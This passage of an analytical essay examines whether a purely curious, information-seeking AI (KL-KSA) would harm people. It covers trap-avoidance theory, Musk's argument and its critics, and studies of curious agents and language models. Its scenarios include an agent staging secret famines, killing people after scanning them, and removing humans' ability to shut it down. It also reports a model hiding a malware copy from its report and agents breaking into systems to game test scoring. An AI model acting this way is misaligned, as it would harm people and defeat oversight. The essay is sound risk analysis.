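The $q$ in these sums is the agent's own forecast, the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. Suppose the agent is considering venting a tank, and the hypotheses on which venting destroys the building have a combined weight of 0.001. With $V=100$, the danger lowers the value of venting by only 0.1 bits, so the agent vents the tank if it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits of information. It does so even though venting is certain to destroy the building if one of those hypotheses is true.

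The agent can learn from most of its mistakes, but not from this one, because it can't learn anything after the explosion. The proof that KL-KSA avoids traps therefore covers only the traps that its beliefs predict. Giving the agent more hypotheses helps only in part. If they include every environment that a computer could simulate, venting the tank is fatal in some and leaving it alone is fatal in others, so the agent's caution depends on how much weight it gives to each group.

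Orseau told Muehlhauser about another limitation of the standard framework, which places the process that chooses the agent's actions outside the environment. The agent can foresee an anvil falling on its body, but it assumes its reasoning will keep working as designed. In reality, that reasoning runs on hardware that heat or magnetic fields can damage and that people can tamper with. If an experiment with strong magnets would corrupt the agent's memory, the agent would still assign that outcome zero probability. Orseau and Ring worked on a framework in which the world computes the agent, but a proof about KL-KSA in the standard framework does not automatically hold there.

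Sometimes the agent could test whether something is a trap by trying it. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.01 to a certain door being a trap that ends all its learning, and 0.99 to the door being harmless. It would recognize the trap on entering, and the door teaches nothing else. Opening the door yields about 0.08 bits but loses $0.01V$ of future information in expectation, so the agent opens it only when $V$ is below about 8 bits. If the weight on the trap is one in a million, opening the door yields far less information, but the expected loss shrinks even faster, and the agent opens it when $V$ is below about 21 bits. An agent with plenty to learn elsewhere therefore does not open a door merely to find out whether it is deadly.

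### Agents that must try everything

Most research on reinforcement learning avoids these problems by assuming ergodicity, meaning that an agent can always return to a state it has left, which rules out traps. In a talk included in the seminar report *Reinforcement Learning*, edited by Auer, Hutter and Orseau (2013), Thomas Dietterich said that this assumption was not appropriate for wildfire in eastern Oregon. People have suppressed all fires there since the early 1900s, and so much fuel has built up that fires now kill even the ponderosa pines, which are well adapted to the small, frequent fires of earlier times.

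Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to reward-seeking agents without it. In their setting, each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value still achievable from its current position. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. Both versions compare the agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent that has fallen into a trap meets the standard at once, because no policy could do better from inside.

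The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action there leads to near-maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill most of its effective horizon.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues proved that for any event, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or loses access to it. Losing access means that after some point the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy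 itself. Agents that meet only the weaker standard face nearly the same result.

The proof rests on a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose an agent pulls a lever 50 times and then never again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st pull and gives the maximal reward forever after it, so the agent's observations fit both environments equally well. There, an agent that never pulls the lever again always falls short of the best achievable value, because its rewards stay below the maximum. But the agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, including this one, so it has to pull the lever again. The same argument applies to the 52nd pull and every later one.

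The lemma applies to whole courses of action as well as single levers. If a course of action has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving ten thousand is below 0.01%. Since the agent never stops making these attempts, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

Cohen and colleagues apply this to the three most interesting agents known to be asymptotically optimal, and find that all three explore in ways that get them destroyed or incapacitated. The first draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The second, BayesExp, follows the policy of KL-KSA during its exploratory periods. The third, Inq, explores in the same way as BayesExp but decides at random when to explore, with a probability that depends on the information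 it expects to gain.

### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

The theorem does not cover KL-KSA, because the lemma depends on reward. The lemma's imaginary environment compels the agent to act by offering maximal rewards forever, but KL-KSA does not value rewards. If its hypotheses all predicted the same observations while it received those rewards, it would have nothing to learn there, and that state would be a trap for it.

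Asymptotic optimality is also a different kind of guarantee, because it requires an agent to do well in every computable environment, however improbable the agent thinks it. KL-KSA maximizes expected information gain, which gives little weight to improbable hypotheses, so it can leave a remote possibility untested while other experiments are expected to yield more information.

Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them, as a child, wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough up. He thought it improbable and never tried, but not knowing troubled him. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it. KL-KSA, by contrast, would stay on the ground as long as it had more than about 0.00002 bits to learn elsewhere, assuming it gave flying a one-in-a-million chance, expected a failed attempt to end its learning, and could learn from the jump only whether it could fly.

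In an online discussion of the result, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, commenters discussed how to weaken the guarantee. One commenter concluded that it is hard to avoid ending up with ordinary expected utility maximization, which weighs environments by how plausible they are. KL-KSA already maximizes expected utility, with information as its utility.

AIXI also averages over its hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. At every step it presses one of two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent puts a weight of 0.5 on the reward staying at 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible switching steps, mostly the early ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

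Initially, trying the second button once is worth 0.5875 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, the weight on "never" rises to 102/103 and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent presses the first button forever. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

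In the same example, KL-KSA, unlike AIXI, would press the second button at every step until that button gave a reward, because it learns nothing from the first button and loses nothing by forgoing the 0.5. If any press of the second button also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending all learning, and KL-KSA could gain 100 bits from other studies, it would lose an expected 0.1 bits per press. After a failed press at step 100, no single later press can yield more than about 0.08 bits, so it would leave the button alone, as AIXI does. Once its other studies could yield only 10 bits, the expected loss would fall to 0.01 bits per press and it would go back to the button. With no other studies, it would keep pressing until the button gave a reward or destroyed it.

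KL-KSA therefore holds back from destructive experiments only while it has other things to learn, and if its prior has finite entropy, those will eventually run out. Its designers proved that it comes to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, which it could not do if it left informative experiments undone forever.

For example, suppose the agent starts with 3,000 bits of uncertainty and has a discount factor of 0.99. Each bit it gains adds to the value $V$ at the step when it arrives and, with a discount, at every earlier step, for a total of at most $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The sum of $V$ over all steps is therefore at most 300,000 on average. Now consider the blackout that would give 0.11 bits to an agent 99% sure which district would be last. As long as the agent could cause that blackout at the next step and still had the same doubt, $V$ would be at least 0.11. By the agent's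 own forecast, this can last at most about 2.7 million steps on average, or about a month if it acts once a second.

By then the agent has caused the blackout, lost the opportunity or settled the question in some other way. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows their agents only the first two outcomes. KL-KSA can also reach the third, which may be the usual one for a capable agent with good evidence. The bound is the same even if the blackout would be sure to end the agent's learning, because causing it would still yield the 0.11 bits. The bound applies unless the agent's prior has infinite entropy, in which case the agent might always have a better question to work on.

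## Would it spare people because people are interesting?

KL-KSA spares an object as long as it can still learn enough from the object. If people were the richest source of information within its reach, this might protect them for a very long time. Elon Musk has defended a version of this idea since April 2023, when he founded the AI company xAI. He said then that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to eradicate humanity because humanity is an interesting part of it. The Decoder (2023) reports that he compared this to humans sparing chimpanzees.

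Musk gave the argument in full in July 2023, in a public audio discussion about the new company. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. He concluded that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one that seeks the truth. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred this to programming morality into a machine, which would require somebody to decide whose morality to use.

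In February 2026, Musk discussed the idea with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know where humanity is going, so it will want humanity to continue. Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but do nothing to help chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. Patel then asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk answered that they were "more interesting than rocks".

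That answer compares people with one very poor alternative. Musk then made the better argument that eliminating humanity would add only a tiny number of robots, all identical, while the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". Here he weighed what an agent would gain by removing people against what it would lose, as KL-KSA would. He called all of this "only probabilities".

He repeated the argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he said that a curious system would find a humanity living on several planets far more worth studying than a dead universe, and would probably keep its distance, as humans do with chimpanzees in a reserve. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

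xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Its website, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, gives its mission as building AI systems that help humanity understand the universe. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*, lists understanding "the true nature of the universe" among the company's aims without naming who is to understand it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that the goal requires humans only if it is humans who are to do the understanding. A knowledge-seeking agent wants to do it itself.

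Musk has also stopped relying on curiosity alone. In 2023 he objected to choosing values for a machine at all, but Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports an interview in which he said he wanted to "imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of thought.

KL-KSA's objective has no term for how interesting something is. The nearest equivalent is the information the agent expects to gain from it over its whole horizon. In those terms, Musk's claim is that the most valuable policies all keep humanity alive and growing.

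### Fruit flies and control groups

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days of the discussion, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". He argued that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

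KL-KSA has no preference for suffering, but it might well run such an experiment. Suppose it is measuring how much a hardship changes people's behavior. It has 1,000 people and takes one reading from each, and the prior variance of the effect and the variance of the noise are both 1. If it knows nothing about how people behave without the hardship, it learns most by splitting them evenly, as Alexander feared. Imposing the hardship on 500 people gives about 4.0 bits of information on the effect, compared with about 3.3 bits for 100 people.

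If the agent already has ample records of people living without the hardship, it needs no comparison group. The best design then imposes the hardship on all 1,000 people and yields about 5.0 bits.

These figures stay the same if the agent is studying a comfort instead of a hardship. An agent that knew misery well from historical records, but had rarely seen people free from want, would use its 1,000 people to study comfort. The agent favors whichever condition it knows less about, so Alexander's experiment is a real possibility but doesn't follow from curiosity alone.

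Alexander also argued that the AI would lose interest in human flourishing once it had learned about it. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, he wrote, and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. KL-KSA would also move on, just as it stopped looking at the beetle when further looks yielded too little information.

Musk described a similar habit in an interview with Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post. When SpaceX simulates rocket flights, it discards the boring ones because "we don't learn anything from those". Tesla has plenty of data on straight roads in sunny weather, so it looks for cases such as two cars almost colliding on a small winding road. Musk was explaining why whoever runs a simulated world would switch off a dull one. But an agent with plenty of data on ordinary lives would likewise learn little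 from a peaceful town.

### Fears that belong to other agents

Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably train an AI to be curious in the intended sense. He gave examples of goals that might look like curiosity during training but lead to different behavior once the AI became powerful. Whether KL-KSA would pursue these goals depends on its exact definition.

In one example, an AI curious about whatever is most complex by some information-theoretic measure might replace humans with random noise, though Alexander himself called this scenario exaggerated. It fits the entropy-seeking agent, but KL-KSA gains nothing from noise that it recognizes as noise. In another, an AI wants to know everything about every atom in the solar system, and empties the solar system so that nothing is left to be unsure about. This would satisfy an agent that minimized its uncertainty about the state of the world,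 whereas KL-KSA seeks information from its observations.

Mowshowitz has a similar objection to Musk's claim that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go. He writes that the question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". But if KL-KSA killed the people of a colony on Mars, it would be no better off than in the locked vault. All its hypotheses about how the colony might have developed would then predict the same empty buildings, so it would never learn which was right.

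Alexander's last example is an AI curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. KL-KSA's hypotheses describe how the world would respond to any action, including actions that lead to more children, so it has no reason to ignore future people.

These answers apply only to an agent that has exactly KL-KSA's objective. If someone tried to train such an agent and it learned a slightly different goal, the result could still be any of Alexander's examples.

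### Dissect a few thousand, then simulate

Alexander's most serious objection applies however curiosity is defined. He doubted that leaving human society intact was an efficient way to study humans. An AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then simulate humans in any situation. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the living as "unnecessary and inconvenient", and run mostly crude simulations. Eventually it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

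KL-KSA would get all of its information from the dissections and the scans. It has unlimited computing power, so it already knows everything its hypotheses imply. If it ran a simulation on a reliable computer, every hypothesis would predict the same output, and it would gain 0 bits. A real machine would have to run the simulation to find out what the scans implied, and could learn a lot from it.

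In both cases, a scan reduces what the agent can still learn from the living person. Suppose watching somebody's whole life would yield 100 bits, and a scan would yield 80 of them at once. After the scan, the agent could learn only 20 more bits by watching, and it would have to wait decades for them.

A harmless scanner saved the beetle because the beetle used up nothing the agent wanted. People need land, food and energy, so even a harmless scan could end their protection by giving the agent most of the information it had been keeping them for.

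A scan of every person would record bodies and brains at one moment, but the agent might still be unsure how well the scan predicted a city's behavior ten years later. To check, it would need a real city. How much it would give up to keep one depends on how widely its hypotheses' predictions about the city still differed.

### What living people could go on teaching

Musk's argument is strongest for a civilization that keeps changing. An agent that understood human anatomy perfectly might still be unable to foresee the next religion or form of government, and dissecting more people would not help.

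But KL-KSA learns nothing from chance events whose odds it already knows, so being hard to predict is not enough. A novelist's next book would be informative only if the agent was still unsure how probable each possible sentence was.

That kind of uncertainty soon shrinks when the set of unknown quantities is fixed. After a thousand readings at the plant's usual setting, for example, there was almost nothing to learn from the next one. An agent would likewise have little left to learn from a population whose way of life never changed, however many people it contained. For the agent to keep learning at a steady rate, people would have to create new things to learn about as fast as it observed them. A growing humanity that kept changing its own institutions might do this, so Musk is right to emphasize growth. His chimpanzee reserve is a worse model, because the agent would finish studying a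 small population that lived as it always had.

People also behave differently when they know they are specimens. Suppose the agent wants to know which of two equally likely ways a free town would react to a food shortage. Testing captives, whose reaction would match the town's three times in four, would yield about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit from observing the town itself. If captivity affects all the captives in the same way, testing more of them adds nothing.

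The agent therefore has a reason to leave some people free, as the researcher had with her flock of birds. It also has a reason to cause the shortage in secret, because it would gain the full bit of information only if the townspeople believed that the harvest had failed naturally. Before the shortage, they would be unable to tell an AI that was planning a famine from Musk's AI that watches from a distance.

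Human researchers are another source of information. They build instruments, travel and publish their results, so an agent can get data by reading those results instead of doing the work itself. The agent would even have a reason to treat researchers decently, because people who feel threatened may hide what they know or stop working.

This reason weakens as machines improve. Musk expects human intelligence to eventually fall below 1% of all intelligence, and an agent that could build its own laboratories would need fewer human ones. KL-KSA would also gain nothing from the researchers' theories, because it already works out all the consequences of every hypothesis on its list. Researchers would be useful to it only for observations that it could not make more easily itself.

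### When keeping people alive pays

The agent compares all of this with what it could do with the same resources if the people were gone. Let $\ell$ be the number of bits per step that living people would teach it, and $a$ the number that their land, energy and materials would yield in the best other use. Let $D$ be the information from a final, destructive study of the people, which takes one step. Each figure counts only information that the agent would not get in any other way. If the rates stay constant, the agent keeps people alive when

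$$\frac{\ell}{1-\gamma}>D+\frac{\gamma a}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \ell>(1-\gamma)D+\gamma a$$

The agent would spare people only if it could learn more from them alive than by using the same resources for something else, and the difference would also have to make up for postponing the destructive study. The same condition decided whether the agent blasted the reef, except that destruction would now save resources instead of the agent's time.

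Suppose each step is a year, $\gamma$ is 0.99, the destructive study would yield 100 bits and the other use 0.5 bits a year. The threshold is then about 1.5 bits a year, so an agent that learns 2 bits a year from living people keeps them. If it finds a use for their resources worth 1.5 bits a year, the threshold rises to about 2.5 and it does not. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the original 0.5 bits, the threshold is about 10.5. (These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones.)

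A harmless scan removes $D$ from the comparison, because the agent can get those bits without killing anyone. But if the scan also reduced what living people could teach the agent from 2 bits a year to 0.4, the agent would learn more by using their resources for something else.

Musk and his critics disagree mainly about the size of $a$. His point about identical robots is that more of the same teaches little. If the agent used extra resources only to repeat its existing measurements, a thousandth more resources would add about 0.0007 bits for each quantity it measured, or 0.07 bits for a hundred quantities. It would therefore learn much more by keeping people who used that thousandth and taught it a single bit.

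Mowshowitz asks why the AI would not make its robots different from one another. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, and suspects that the lizard-people would start to look better after the AI had studied humans for a thousand years. If each additional unit of resources let the agent study something new, the returns would not diminish. An agent that learned 1 bit per step from people and 10,000 from everything else would then gain about 10 bits per step by taking the thousandth of the resources that people use.

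The share of resources that people use could also become extremely small. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an agent that had spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. People would be in more danger while the agent was still confined to the Earth and competing with them for land and electricity. Even after it had spread, the agent would need to have something to learn from people, since otherwise it would use the Earth's sunlight too.

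Living people can also switch the agent off. If it could learn another 1,000 bits in total, and there was a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that people would shut it down, it would expect to lose about 1 bit a year by keeping them alive. In the example above, that would raise the threshold from 1.5 bits to 2.5, which is more than the people teach. The agent might not have to kill them, though, because it could take away their means of shutting it down and still learn most of what they had to teach.

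### Kept alive, but how?

Even if the condition holds, the agent does not need everyone. When it measures a trait that all people share, with the prior and noise variances both equal to 1, readings from 1,000 people yield about 5.0 bits and readings from 8 billion yield about 16.4, a little more than three times as much information from 8 million times as many people. Some questions do require large populations, such as how a city of ten million works. An agent interested in those questions would keep cities, though perhaps not many of each kind.

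If humanity stays on Earth, an agent studying whole civilizations has only one example. Settling other planets would give it more, so KL-KSA might well want the multiplanetary humanity that Musk hopes for. But an experimenter with several examples usually learns more by treating them differently. If KL-KSA knew less about famine than about prosperity, it might give one planet plenty of everything and another a century of famine, because it would expect to learn more that way than from two prosperous planets.

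Mowshowitz thinks it implausible that leaving people alone would be the best way for an AI to get what interests it. His view fits the formal objective, under which watching people would have to yield more information than any form of interference. He also asks whether people would have a good time in a world that an AI had optimized for how interesting they were to it.

It might, up to a point. Hungry and frightened people have little time to invent things, so an agent could probably learn more from a healthy, educated population. That would give it a reason to keep people well, unless it could learn more from their misery or learn as much from an arrangement that took fewer resources. Its objective doesn't include how people feel about their lives, so their feelings would affect its choices only through effects it could observe.

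The agent would not have to keep whole people. Alexander imagines an AI for which the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and loses interest in everything else about people, such as what they like to eat. KL-KSA would choose the fingers if it had more left to learn from them than from the rest of the body, but not for their complexity alone.

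The chimpanzee reserves are weak evidence for Musk's view because people's motives for them are mixed. Most people who support a reserve want the chimpanzees to live whether or not anyone learns anything from them. KL-KSA does not have this goal, and would keep a reserve for humans only as long as it could not learn more by using the land for something else.

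## Do existing AI systems harm things out of curiosity?

No program can run KL-KSA exactly, so the evidence comes from programs with a similar goal and from programs trained for other purposes. Researchers have built several agents that earn reward directly for information or novelty, mostly in small simulated worlds where damage is easy to count.

### Ice and lava

The mazes that Aslanides and colleagues used in 2017 contained nothing that could hurt an agent. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, added ice and lava to theirs. The agent can step forward or turn left or right on a grid. It moves reliably on ordinary floor, but on ice it slips and may end up elsewhere. Lava kills it. The agent starts in a corner and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

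The study compares three internal rewards that drove the agents to explore. Novelty rewards the agent for being in states it has seldom visited, whether or not it learns anything there. Information gain rewards it for the amount by which it expects the next result to change its forecasts. Empowerment rewards it for influence over what happens next, which the study measures as the information that the agent's choice of action carries about the resulting state. Empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, if three actions lead reliably to three different states, and 0 if all three lead to the same random spread of states.

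The simpler type of agent in the study kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Mantiuk and colleagues ran it five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps per run. The agent that sought only information gain discovered more of the grid than any other, but it kept trying to predict its slips on the ice more exactly and often slid into the lava. The agent that sought only empowerment never died and never left its starting state, because a floor tile where every action works as intended already offers the maximum empowerment.

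A third agent received the sum of information gain and empowerment. It explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it found it had no control there, and discovered more states per death than the agent driven by information gain alone.

An ideal knowledge-seeker would spend some time on the ice too. Suppose that an action on the ice either works or slips, and that the agent initially considers every probability of slipping equally likely. The first attempt yields about 0.28 bits of information. If half the attempts slip, the eleventh yields about 0.06 bits and the 101st about 0.007. If the agent knows that the floor is predictable, it learns all it can about the floor from one attempt. Ice therefore stays informative for longer, but the information from each attempt shrinks toward zero.

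The agent probably took such risks because it lost little by dying. The study counts repeated deaths within a run, so the agent evidently restarted after each death and lost only the learning it missed on the way back. If that learning was worth 1 bit, the agent would accept a 10% risk of dying in lava to gain anything more than 0.1 bits. The deaths therefore don't contradict the proof that KL-KSA avoids traps, but they do show how a knowledge-seeker behaves when it expects to restart after dying.

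The agent was also the only thing in the grid that could be harmed. Empowerment kept the agent out of the lava because the lava threatened the agent's own control, and would not have protected a bystander. Outside the grid, an agent that valued influence over its surroundings might well seek influence over people.

Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3, a program that learns its own compact description of the world from images, and ran it for a million steps. The pattern was similar, though combining the two rewards helped less. In another set of grids, some with randomly moving walls, the agent driven by information gain fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues note that theory predicts otherwise, since information gain should ignore pure chance.

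The reward calculation explains much of this. It compares the program's forecast of the next state with its description of that state after looking. If a wall is equally likely to move to either of two places, the forecast is 50–50 and looking always reveals where the wall went, so the program gets 1 bit of reward at every step for as long as it watches. The DreamerV3 agent's reward is therefore closer to that of the entropy-seeking agent, even though it is called information gain.

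The agent that sought novelty failed in another way. DreamerV3's description of the world keeps changing while it learns, so familiar places kept looking new to the agent, and it was rewarded for changes in its own memory. It took the least varied actions of all the agents. Orseau's argument that an agent cannot fake knowledge does not extend to novelty, so a designer who chose novelty because it is easier to compute would lose that protection.

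### Robots that explore

Robots could in principle give better evidence because they can break real objects, but research on curious robots tends to measure how well they learn. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots without a curiosity reward needed 120,000 rounds of training to reach 80.8% success on their tasks, twice as many as robots with the full reward needed. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) trained robot arms, one with a humanlike hand, for up to 10 million steps in simulation, where they could not break real objects. It compared five ways of exploring by how accurately the robot's model reconstructed camera images.

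Some rewards would favor damage if the robot were strong enough to cause it. *Autonomous Embodied Agents*, a 2025 thesis on indoor robots, describes an "impact-based" reward that encourages a robot to make each observation as different as possible from the last. A robot that can only drive around earns this reward by turning corners and entering new rooms. A robot with arms would also be rewarded for pulling down a bookcase. KL-KSA would pull it down only if it was unsure what would happen, and doing so once would usually resolve that uncertainty.

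Robot researchers who do count collisions often study robots with goals other than satisfying curiosity. *CARE* (2025) tested a collision-avoidance layer on robots that wandered through unfamiliar places without a destination. With the layer, they traveled 2.9 to 10.7 times as far before first hitting something, though one of them, a Locobot, still averaged only about 22 meters. The robots gained nothing by colliding. One cause was that the camera swung past an obstacle and lost sight of it before the robot's body had finished turning. A curious robot with the same camera would hit things for that reason too, so counting all its collisions would overstate the harm caused by its curiosity.

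*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) scores ground robots on how many states they explore and how often they violate a safety limit. In its trials a violation ends the exploring, so it is more like one of KL-KSA's traps than a death in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid. *GLEAM* (2025) trains a program to map indoor scenes by rewarding it each time it covers more of the scene, and penalizes collisions to discourage "hazardous exploration". Its designers evidently did not expect the coverage reward alone to prevent collisions.

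Testing whether curiosity makes a robot more destructive would require running the same robot, with the same camera and task, with and without the curiosity reward, and counting what it broke each time. The lava grid experiment is closer to this test than the robot studies are, but a grid is much simpler than a real kitchen.

### Language models that weigh knowledge against safety

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are a different case, because their training does not usually reward information for its own sake. They learn to continue human text and then to give answers or complete tasks that their developers approve of. Any curiosity they have is probably a by-product of this training.

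*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 advanced models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for curiosity, defined as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or the authorized scope. One of its two curiosity tests, Decision Curiosity, consists of 150 multiple-choice questions in which a model can explore something unknown only by giving up some safety. The score is the proportion of questions on which the model chooses to explore.

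KL-KSA would score close to 1 on such a test. It would reject the unknown option only if it could learn more from the other one, or if the loss of safety also cut off its later learning. Low scores would therefore be evidence that current models don't resemble KL-KSA.

Huang and colleagues found that curiosity was generally lower than the strongest of the other motives they tested, and interpret this as weak exploration beyond the assigned task. The curiosity score they chart for each model is the average of Decision Curiosity and a second test, which measures how often the model asks the user for clarification on 200 ambiguous requests.

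The score is hard to interpret as a measure of danger because it averages the two rates. Asking users what they meant is harmless and often the right thing to do, but a model that always asked and never accepted a loss of safety would score 0.5, the same as one that never asked and always accepted the loss. Qwen3.5-27B, the model on which Huang and colleagues tested remedies, scored no higher than 0.3 for curiosity, so its rate of risky exploration could have been anything from 0 to 0.6.

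If a model chose the risky option on 30% of 150 independent questions, sampling error alone would be about 7 percentage points either way, so differences of a few points between models mean little. If each question had one risky option, a program that answered at random would score 0.5 with two options per question and 0.25 with four. Huang and colleagues do not print any of the questions, so readers can't judge how attractive the unknown was or how serious the consequences were.

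The study also tested models with software tools in 20 contained scenarios, five of which give curiosity as the motive. In one, the model had to analyze a piece of malicious software and then destroy it. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B kept a hidden copy and left this out of its report. But the operator had given it standing instructions to archive the dangerous part before deleting the sample, so obedience explains its behavior at least as well as curiosity does. To isolate curiosity, an investigator would have to remove that instruction and see whether the model still kept the copy.

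### Whether the scores measure curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents "explore stochastically" and are not curious in the formal sense. After training, a language model is a fixed function that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. The program then draws from those probabilities. Making the draw more random, or drawing ten answers and keeping the best, makes behavior more varied but does not improve the model's predictions of its surroundings.

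They call an agent "curious" only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep the improvement after the original observations are no longer in its working text. For open-ended research, they add a fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate. KL-KSA satisfies the first four by construction.

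Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of two agents investigating a new material. One generates a varied list of hypotheses, tests them in any order and records each failure. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for every possible experiment, then runs the experiment that will best distinguish between the hypotheses. The two may look equally curious to a casual observer.

Language models do learn from their working text, and as examples accumulate there, a model's forecasts shift much as Bayes' rule would shift them. Amayuelas and colleagues largely concede this and grant that such learning can satisfy the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the others because the task, not the expected learning, determines what the model does next, and because the learning is lost when the text is gone.

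Their objection that the function itself stays fixed is less convincing, because KL-KSA's policy is also a fixed rule from histories to actions, and its changing weights only summarize the history. KL-KSA differs from a language model in that its rule picks the action expected to teach it most. So their argument depends mostly on the third condition, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given model meets it. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. They would say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in those systems.

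Decision Curiosity does not demonstrate it either. A model may choose to open a sealed file because people in stories about sealed files usually open them. To test for the formal kind of curiosity, an experimenter could hold the loss of safety constant and vary how much the file was likely to reveal. A knowledge-seeker would open the file more often when it expected to gain more bits of information. If it already believed an exact description of the contents, it would have no more reason to open the file. A model that kept opening the file at the same rate would be following a habit.

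Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar check, in which the agent chooses between actions that serve its task about equally well. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the agent's internal reward for learning.

A risky choice made at random is no safer than one made out of curiosity. If a model opens quarantined files one time in ten because of a random draw, a thousand opportunities will produce about a hundred openings. But a knowledge-seeker would get better at finding the most informative experiments, including destructive ones, as its skill grew, while random exploration does not seek them out. Decision Curiosity scores are therefore better evidence of how often today's models accept a loss of safety than of how a real knowledge-seeker would behave.

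Experiments on working agents suggest that their curiosity is currently weak. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on three standard sets of computer tasks. They placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, then recorded whether the agent saw it and whether it acted on it.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or examined it |
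|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | over 90% | at most 6% |

In AppWorld, the help text stated that one command would return the whole solution. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this in 97.5% of its runs but called the command in 0.5%. It solved about 43% of the tasks, compared with 40.5% when no solution was available.

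Some of this restraint may be honesty, because developers train models not to cheat and a file containing the answer looks like an invitation to do so. Indifference probably explains more of it. When Engländer and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason for longer on the command-line tasks, the share of runs in which it used or examined the solution rose from 11% to 37%. If honesty were the main reason for the restraint, longer reasoning should have lowered that share. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to look into what they had found.

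Further training on a narrow set of tasks also made Engländer and colleagues' models ignore more of what they came across. But instructions to explore before acting improved results even on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Developers who want better agents therefore have a reason to encourage them to investigate unexpected things, so the evidence of curiosity, now weak, may become stronger.

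### Information as a means

An agent can also seek information as a means to another goal. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a test would score them, which they could use to pass it.

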